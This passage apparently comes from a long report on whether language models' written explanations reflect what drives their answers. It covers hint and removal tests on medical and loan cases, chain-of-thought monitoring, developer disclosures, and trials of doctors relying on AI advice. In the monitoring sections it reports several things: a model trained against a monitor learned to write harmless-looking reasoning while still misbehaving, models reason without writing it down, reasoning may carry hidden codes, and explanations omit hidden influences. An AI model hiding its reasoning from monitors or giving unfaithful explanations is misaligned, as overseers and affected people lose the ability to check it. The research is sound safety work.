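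This is a good reason not to read a disclosure rate of 25% as meaning that 75% of a model's explanations are invented. The rate also covers only questions on which a planted hint changed the answer, so it doesn't measure how often hidden influences occur in ordinary use. But the objection is of limited help to the refused applicant. If the note changed the outcome, she needs to know about it to contest the decision, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate for that purpose whether a researcher calls it unfaithful or incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept the caution about hint tests but still regard any notable rate of omission as dangerous. They add that even a high disclosure rate wouldn't show that the explanations are complete, because the model might mention the hint and still leave out other factors.

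### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the answer to fit the explanation. One model gives an answer with reasons. A second model lists the facts in the input that the first model did not cite as reasons, and deletes them. The first model then answers again in a new conversation, using only the shortened text. In the nursing example, the second model would delete the candidates' genders, so gender could no longer influence the choice.

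On questions with planted hints, the method made the explanations much more faithful. The correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cited it as a reason rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so a bank could use it with a commercial service.

The method works best when the uncredited facts ought to be irrelevant. If the explanation for a diagnosis failed to mention that the patient is pregnant, the method would delete the pregnancy from the notes and produce a second answer without it. The new explanation might be more faithful, but the diagnosis could be worse. A hospital could instead show the doctor the list of uncredited facts and leave the notes unchanged.

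### The newborn case

A removal test checks whether the facts that a model does cite affect its answer. In September 2026, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied one to six models and 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Each model wrote out its reasoning, listed the key clinical concepts and chose an answer. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score is

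causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

One question describes a girl born at 38 weeks with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which finding was most likely, GPT-4o mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, in which part of chromosome 22 is missing. It cited five concepts:

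| Cited concept | Answer after its removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged |
| Heart defects | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60. Bolla and colleagues describe the other two concepts as rationalisations that the model added afterwards.

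Most scores were lower. Across all 900 combinations of model and question, 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense. The average score was 0.212 when the model answered correctly and 0.398 when it answered incorrectly. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. They warn doctors not to treat a correct answer as evidence of sound reasoning.

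The warning is sensible, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

### Why good evidence can score zero

A model can use a fact even if removing that fact doesn't change its answer. For example, a simple model might count how many of five findings a patient has (breathlessness, chest pain, a fast pulse, a swollen calf and recent surgery) and suggest a blood clot in the lung if there are at least three. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four and the answer stays the same, so an explanation that lists all five gets a faithfulness score of 0/5, even though the model counted them all. If a patient has only three, removing any one changes the answer, so an explanation that lists all three scores 3/3.

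The model treats both patients the same way, and both explanations are faithful. The first explanation scores zero because the evidence is stronger than it needs to be. Easy questions tend to have this kind of redundant evidence, and models tend to answer them correctly. Correct answers could therefore score lower than incorrect ones even if every explanation were faithful.

The study's results fit this account. Scores rose with difficulty, which Bolla and colleagues judged by how well the six models did on each question. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, had an average score of 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts on easy questions, though they call the result exploratory because only 23 questions counted as hard. Redundant evidence would produce the same pattern, and removing one concept at a time does not show which explanation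 is correct. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort the scores and recommend removing several concepts together in future work.

It is also unclear what the researchers removed in the newborn case. DiGeorge syndrome was the model's own conclusion and does not appear in the printed question. Parathyroid hormone appears only in the answer option the model chose. If the researchers removed that option along with the concept, the answer had to change. Without these two conclusions, three of the concepts the model cited remain, all facts about the mother and baby. Only one of the three changed the answer when removed, which gives a score of 0.33 instead of 0.60.

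### Answers that change anyway

The removal test can also give scores that are too high, because a model's answer can change between runs even when the question doesn't. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, two runs of the same question will disagree 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. If the split is 60% to 40%, they will disagree 48% of the time. A tester who removed nothing could therefore record an average score of 0.095 in the first case and 0.48 in the second.

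Models are usually less consistent when they are wrong, so chance alone could raise the scores of incorrect answers. In the study, scores were lower where the model's answers were more consistent (a correlation of −0.466). Bolla and colleagues take this as evidence that consistent answers may rely on stable shortcuts, but random changes would produce a correlation in the same direction.

The study also includes a rewording test, which gives a rough idea of how often answers change when the facts stay the same. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question three times, with instructions to keep all the clinical details. For the newborn, one of the three versions changed the answer. If every removal had a one-in-three chance of changing the answer, whatever the researchers removed, at least three of the five removals would change it about 21% of the time. Three rewordings are too few for a good estimate,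 and the one that changed the answer seems to have replaced the small jaw and cleft palate with the vaguer "distinct facial features".

The averages for all 150 questions are more informative:

| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 14% | 33% |
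| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question was at least as likely to change the answer as removing a concept the model had called important, so these models' scores are weak evidence about their explanations. For DeepSeek and MedGemma, removing a concept changed the answer more than twice as often as rewording did, so at least some of the cited concepts probably affected the answers. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question, while removing a concept may alter only a few words.

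The study also doesn't show how faithful the explanations of the leading models of late 2026 are. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and three of the other models tested have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. But a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers might well choose one of about that size. OpenBioLLM changed its answer after half of the rewordings, which would be reason enough to reject it.

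### Removing steps from the reasoning

Other studies remove parts of the model's chain of thought and leave the patient's details unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, blanked out one reasoning step at a time on 100 MedQA questions. According to Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removals corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled correct ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

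Redundancy also complicates these results. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers can't tell from removing one step whether the model didn't need it or whether its content also appears elsewhere in the reasoning. The network itself can have more than one way to reach an answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it can recall the answer in other ways.

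*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) used a wider set of tests on 14 models and four medical benchmarks. In 72.9% of cases where the researchers made a clinically meaningful edit to the question, the model neither mentioned the new evidence nor changed its answer. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of those edits, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The fault was that the written reasoning ignored the change.

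Two other results from the same study are harder to explain away. Corrupting the chain of thought barely changed accuracy, and models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than models that answered directly. The written reasoning seems to have contributed little to the answers, at least on these questions.

### A better test for a hospital

A hospital can avoid the worst of these problems by running every version of a case many times and comparing the rates. Suppose a model suggests a blood clot and cites a swollen calf and recent surgery. The hospital runs each version of the notes 100 times and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

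| Version of the notes | Runs that suggest a clot |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 |
| Reworded | 93 |
| Without the swollen calf | 92 |
| Without the surgery | 91 |
| Without both | 30 |
| Without two facts the model did not cite | 94 |

Neither cited fact seems to matter when removed alone, but removing both shows that the model relied on them and that either one was nearly enough on its own. The last row is a control to check that the drop to 30 wasn't caused simply by shortening the notes. If the model had kept suggesting a clot after the hospital removed every fact it cited, that would have shown that something missing from its explanation was producing the answer.

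That missing factor might be memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models sometimes give the same answer even after a tester deletes all the relevant words, because they rely on what they learned in training. MedQA has been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions before. A hospital should test the model on its own recent cases, which the model cannot have memorised.

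Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that deleting a comma can change a model's answer, and that unnatural text with gaps may produce behaviour that ordinary text would not. They doubt that existing removal tests suit language models at all. The repeated runs, rewordings and controls address part of this criticism. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for tests of this kind, including a way to filter out cases where random variation obscures the effect of a change.

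The bank can use a simpler check that also helps the applicant. It asks the model what would have to change in her file for the loan to be approved, makes that change, and submits the new file in a separate conversation. If the answer was that debt payments of 30% would be enough, but the model still rejects the file at 30%, the explanation was wrong. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar checks and found that results varied widely with the model and the dataset. A good result on one task is therefore no reason to trust the same model's explanations on another.

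### Whether unfaithful reasons can still be useful

Many researchers rely on written reasoning without testing it. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify what each one claimed about interpretability. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40% for medical papers, but that is only 14 of 35 papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 56%. For law and finance, it was 3 of 13. These figures don't measure how often the assumption is false.

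Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision unless someone has tested it, though they don't want people to stop reading it. They consider this standard fair even though people also rationalise their own decisions. In critical fields, they argue, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often use a model's reasoning without such a check.

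Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate, whether or not those reasons describe how it reached its answer. A model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. If it cites a swollen calf, the doctor can examine the calf. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they cite studies in which people were often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer was wrong.

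Their approach suits the doctor much better than the applicant. A sound argument helps the doctor determine whether the patient has a clot, but the applicant wants to know what caused the refusal, and a sound argument about her debts may not tell her that.

There is also direct evidence that written reasons carry some information about a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how a model would answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. They measured the benefit as

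gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations correct a third of the mistakes, a gain of about 33% (0.10/0.30). Actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and every model tested gave explanations that helped.

Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions on which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. Gemma's explanations made the predictions worse, with a gain of −19%. Qwen's gain was −8%, with a range that included zero. An explanation may therefore be a fair guide to a model's usual behaviour but still mislead an auditor when something hidden has influenced the answer, which is the kind of case an audit is meant to find.

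### Reading the reasoning to catch problems

The standard for written reasoning is lower when people use it only as a warning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this kind of monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

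The helpline could use its model's reasoning in a similar way. If the chain of thought about the person who has given away a cat and paid all the bills includes "these may be preparations for suicide", the helpline can alert a counsellor immediately, whether or not those words caused the model's reply. If there is no such warning, the helpline has learned very little about whether the person is safe, because the model may have missed the danger or responded to it without writing it down.

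Some researchers expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as rows of dots. Better performance with a longer chain therefore doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning written in it.

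Training can make written reasoning either more or less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a method that rewards chains of thought for carrying more information about the model's output, without training against a monitor. The method made three models with deliberately degraded reasoning easier to monitor.

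### What developers could disclose

A model can also reason without writing anything down, using only the computation inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models are increasingly able to solve hard problems this way. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve this ability. This is a new form of the trade-off between performance and transparency, because a model that gets better at predicting text may also leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

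Users cannot easily measure this for themselves. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators that developers should publish for each major model:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
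| Faithfulness | Scores on several different tests |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that a monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone |

The faithfulness indicator needs several tests because each detects a different problem. Hint tests are used to find reasons that a model made up after settling on its answer. Corrupting or deleting the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the reasoning, rather than the question, can reveal a hidden code. If the model does worse when given a paraphrase of its reasoning, the original wording carried information that a reader could not see.

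Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed uplift but only part of what the other four indicators require, and none reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The companies also define and measure these properties differently, so a buyer can't compare their scores. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) proposes that every leading developer also publish how much its models can do without written reasoning, and how this changes as the models get better at predicting text.

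Publishing such figures does not oblige a developer to act on them. As Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. But a hospital could ask about the figures before it signs a contract. It could request faithfulness scores on medical cases, the exact model version the developer tested, and access to the raw chain of thought. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, since competitors could train their own models on it, and many users may see only a summary. If the hospital gets only a summary, it should run its hint and removal tests on the summary, because that is what its doctors will read.

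## Testing the person and the model together

A doctor can read a faithful explanation and still make the wrong decision, either by accepting a bad suggestion or by rejecting a good one. Hint tests and removal tests don't measure this, because they examine only the model and its reasons. A hospital that plans to give its doctors a model also needs to test the doctors and the model together, to find out how often doctors using it reach the right diagnosis.

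### Relying too much and too little

A person relies on a model to the extent that its advice shapes their decision. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A hospital can measure both by tracking the share of correct suggestions and the share of wrong suggestions that its doctors accept. A useful explanation would raise the first share without raising the second.

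A doctor who agrees with a model has not necessarily relied on it, since the doctor might have chosen the same diagnosis unaided. Researchers can separate the two by asking for an answer before they show the advice. For numerical estimates, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a standard measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

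Suppose a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40%, and settles on 35%. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the model and 1 if the officer adopts its estimate.

The hospital should also compare the team's accuracy with that of the person alone and the model alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the term complementary performance for a team that is more accurate than either. Few early studies of explanations found this. Bansal and colleagues list eight in which people did better with an explained model than without one, but in all eight the model alone would have done better still. In one, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the model alone with 87.0%,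 and the two together with 74.6%.

### How accuracy and overreliance can rise together

Suppose a model suggests the right diagnosis in 85 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 80% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the doctor accepts 95% and 70%. After rejecting a suggestion, the doctor finds the right diagnosis in half of the cases where the model was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong. (All these figures are invented.)

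| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Rejects right advice, but gets there anyway | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Rejects wrong advice and finds the right diagnosis | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| **Correct diagnoses** | **82.8** | **85.6** |
| Accepts wrong advice | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Rejects advice and makes own mistake | 12.7 | 3.9 |

The explanations raise the team's accuracy from about 83% to 86%, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would keep them. But the doctor now accepts 10.5 wrong suggestions instead of 4.5. The doctor is also worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. Accuracy rises only because the doctor accepts more advice of every kind, and most of it is right.

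The explanations lead the doctor to accept 6 more of the model's errors and make about 8.8 fewer of their own, so whether this is an improvement depends partly on which kind of error does more harm. Patients are worse off if an accepted error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as one of the doctor's own. An accepted error could be that harmful if, for example, the doctor stops ordering tests once the model has given a convincing reason.

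The benefit also depends on how accurate the model is. With the same acceptance rates, explanations raise the team's accuracy only if the model is right in more than about 76% of cases. At a hospital with unusual patients, for whom the model is right 70% of the time, switching on the explanations would lower the team's accuracy from 75.6% to 73.7%.

The team beats the model alone only if the doctor corrects more of the model's errors than the doctor introduces by rejecting right advice:

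(1 − a)(1 − w)t > a(1 − r)(1 − s)

Here a is the model's accuracy, r and w are the shares of right and wrong advice the doctor accepts, and s and t are the shares of cases the doctor solves after rejecting right and wrong advice. Without explanations, the doctor corrects 6.3 errors per 100 cases and introduces 8.5, so the hospital would get more correct diagnoses by always following the model. With explanations, the doctor corrects 2.7 and introduces 2.1, so the team gets just over half a case more right per 100 than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rose to 95% and nothing else changed, the team would do worse than the model in both conditions. A more accurate model therefore makes it harder to justify a human reviewer on accuracy alone.

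### Clear models and missed mistakes

The pattern in the invented example resembles what researchers found before language models were widely used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people, across four experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some saw the formula with its coefficients, while others saw only its output. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight.

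People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact formula as a black box. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gave far too high a price because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

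This result matters for models that are interpretable by design, because the coefficients were a perfectly faithful explanation. People most likely failed because they had too much to read and overlooked the unusual apartments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear formula almost disappeared. People also corrected more mistakes when they made their own estimate before seeing the formula. A bank could do both by flagging unusual applications and having loan officers write down their own judgement first.

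Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate, which gave the person a better chance to contribute. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when the model showed only its answer and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right). Accuracy was about the same, at 88%, when the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the model.

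On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the model's confidence figure didn't improve the teams' results. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews they helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because the cases it got wrong were easy for most people. The participants were online workers doing short tasks, and Bansal and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to experts such as doctors.

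### Explanations, sources and doubt in a model's answers

A language model usually explains its answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect people who don't know the answer. They showed 308 people answers to hard yes-or-no and either-or questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

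| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

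Sources alone gave the best overall result in this experiment, with 52.6% of final answers correct, against 47.7% for explanations alone. But half of the model's answers were wrong by design. If 85% had been right and people had behaved the same way, explanations alone would have done slightly better than sources alone (69.1% to 67.2%), and the two together would have done best (71.4%). So a hospital needs to know its own model's error rate before it can use results like these to choose a format.

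Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source, although every link was real and relevant. The links that language models supply are not always real or relevant. Showing the evidence beside the suggestion, with no click needed, might work better.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One answer, for example, stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, lay readers will lose one of the few warning signs they use as models write more coherently.

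Other features of the text, such as its length, raise readers' trust without giving them better reason for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence separated them better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

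The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to their reliability, but their explanations did not reflect it. Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure". This made people's estimates of the model's reliability more accurate, but it did not improve the answers they chose themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. Knowing that advice is doubtful helps only people who can find a better answer or pass the question to someone else.

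### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice affects even doctors, who know far more about their subject than these participants did. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simple category labels, so fluent writing did not cause these drops.

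*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

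Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points.

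The trial is good evidence for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The US Food and Drug Administration is also concerned about this bias. The trial had no group of doctors working without the model, so it does not show that they would have done better unaided. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a much higher share than a hospital should tolerate. The figures therefore describe how doctors respond to wrong advice, and the hospital has to find out separately how often its own model gives wrong advice.

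A warning can reduce the damage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Along with the model's recommendations, half of the doctors saw its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a score that averaged the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. Nobody knows which of the two cues helped, and the traffic light would fail whenever all the models share a mistake. Still, together the cues improved the doctors' work without explaining how ChatGPT reached its advice.

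### When explanations help

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a scan and a short description for every case. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

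Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without a model, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. They accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave the model's wrong first choice as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list creates an illusion of completeness, so that doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. This is worrying for a hospital whose model might omit a diagnosis such as a blood clot.

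Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though it still did in another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. The model was also wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, so a few unusual cases could have determined how often radiologists seemed to catch its mistakes.

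The trial shows that explanations need not increase overreliance, at least among specialists who can compare the model's reasoning with the scan. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the trial gives no reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer the team to the model. The model also did better alone in an earlier trial with 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024). Doctors with access to a model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

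A study of rare bone and joint diseases had a better result. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared 1,680 diagnoses that doctors made before and after they saw a model's suggestions. After seeing the suggestions, doctors corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and kept all 808 that were already right. Some of the improvement may have come from considering the cases a second time. But a good model has much to add when doctors know too little about a disease to have a firm view, and doctors who have already found the right answer may recognise that it is right.

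### Good advice that people ignore

Most laboratory studies focus on people relying too much on a model, but a trial in ordinary clinics found that clinicians relied on it too little. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 103 Kenyan clinical officers a language model that checked their notes as they wrote. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the group with the model did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

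Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, the most serious kind. They rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were not clinically justified.

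These patients may therefore have missed some of the model's benefit because of underreliance, though the trial can't show that they would have recovered more often if the officers had followed the model. An officer may also have had reasons for rejecting its advice that the reviewers couldn't see in the notes, such as a medicine being out of stock. A hospital that trained its staff only to distrust the model could make underreliance worse. Hospitals should measure how often staff reject correct advice as carefully as they measure how often staff accept wrong advice.

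### What conversation changes

People should be able to catch a model's errors by asking it questions, but many don't ask, and explanations seem to make them less inclined to. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they would ask a follow-up question for 71.4% of right answers given alone, but only 28.2% of those given with an explanation. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 91.2% of students listed the right diagnosis among their top five with the model's help, compared with 47.1% without it, but half of the students with the model asked it no follow-up questions.

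Members of the public face a further difficulty in deciding what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 lay people ten medical scenarios and asked what they would do and which conditions might be responsible. A later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the results. The three language models did well on their own, but people who used them were no better than a control group at deciding what to do, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The users gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions they got back, and neither problem shows up in a benchmark that gives the model a complete description of the patient.

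A model may also reinforce what the person already believes. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) describes how sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can combine with people's habit of seeking evidence for what they already think. A doctor who asks "Could this be a chest infection?" may get a well-written argument that it is. Asking again may not produce any new evidence, but the doctor may still take the repeated answer as confirmation.

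Fluent writing might make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The results on longer explanations are consistent with this, although participants rated single answers rather than holding conversations.

The effects of attachment are harder to assess. Someone who writes to the same chatbot every night may come to trust it as they would a friend, because it is patient and always available. That trust could make them more willing to describe a danger they have hidden from everyone else, but it could equally make them follow bad advice or put off calling a person. None of these experiments followed members of the public who kept using a model for weeks, so a helpline cannot use them to predict which effect would be stronger.

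People in distress should not have to catch the model's errors. Someone who feels like a burden to their family may take agreement as proof. If they write "they'd be better off without me" and the model's sympathetic reply seems to accept that, a notice that AI can make mistakes won't help. The helpline itself has to prevent or catch such replies.

### Questioning the model

Some researchers think conversation is a better way to understand a model than any fixed explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model act somewhat like a teacher. Over several exchanges, it would estimate what the person knows and where they are confused, then adapt its explanations and suggest things to explore. The person would gradually learn to predict how the model behaves.

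Letting readers ask questions about an explanation could suit their different needs. The refused applicant might first ask what a debt ratio is, then whether paying off her car loan would help. A doctor might skip the definitions and ask why the model ranked an infection above a clot.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that the method needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, because it covers only what comes up in the conversation. They consider other methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work. The method is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of it and no two conversations are alike. Since a conversation leaves no fixed explanation for an auditor to inspect, they suggest having the model write a summary at the end. Their examples are mostly hypothetical, and they report no trial in which people made better decisions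 using the method.

A bank should also connect the conversation to its decision system. If the applicant asks whether paying off the car loan would change the result, the system should rerun the decision with that change to her file. Definitions and general guidance can come from the language model alone. The applicant can then use the conversation to work out what to ask without relying on the language model to predict the result.

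### A minimal trial

A hospital can run a fairly small trial to find out how its own doctors respond to its own model. The trial should use past cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, so that errors planted in the model's answers cannot harm a patient.

1. **Choose the groups.** Randomly assign doctors to work with their usual resources only, with the model's suggestion, or with the suggestion and its explanation, displayed exactly as they would be in use. Score the model alone on the same kind of cases.
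2. **Plant errors.** Give each doctor 20 cases with wrong advice in six of them. Take the errors from the model's real mistakes where possible, and include omissions, such as a list without the blood clot. Use many different errors, so that one unusually obvious mistake can't decide the result.
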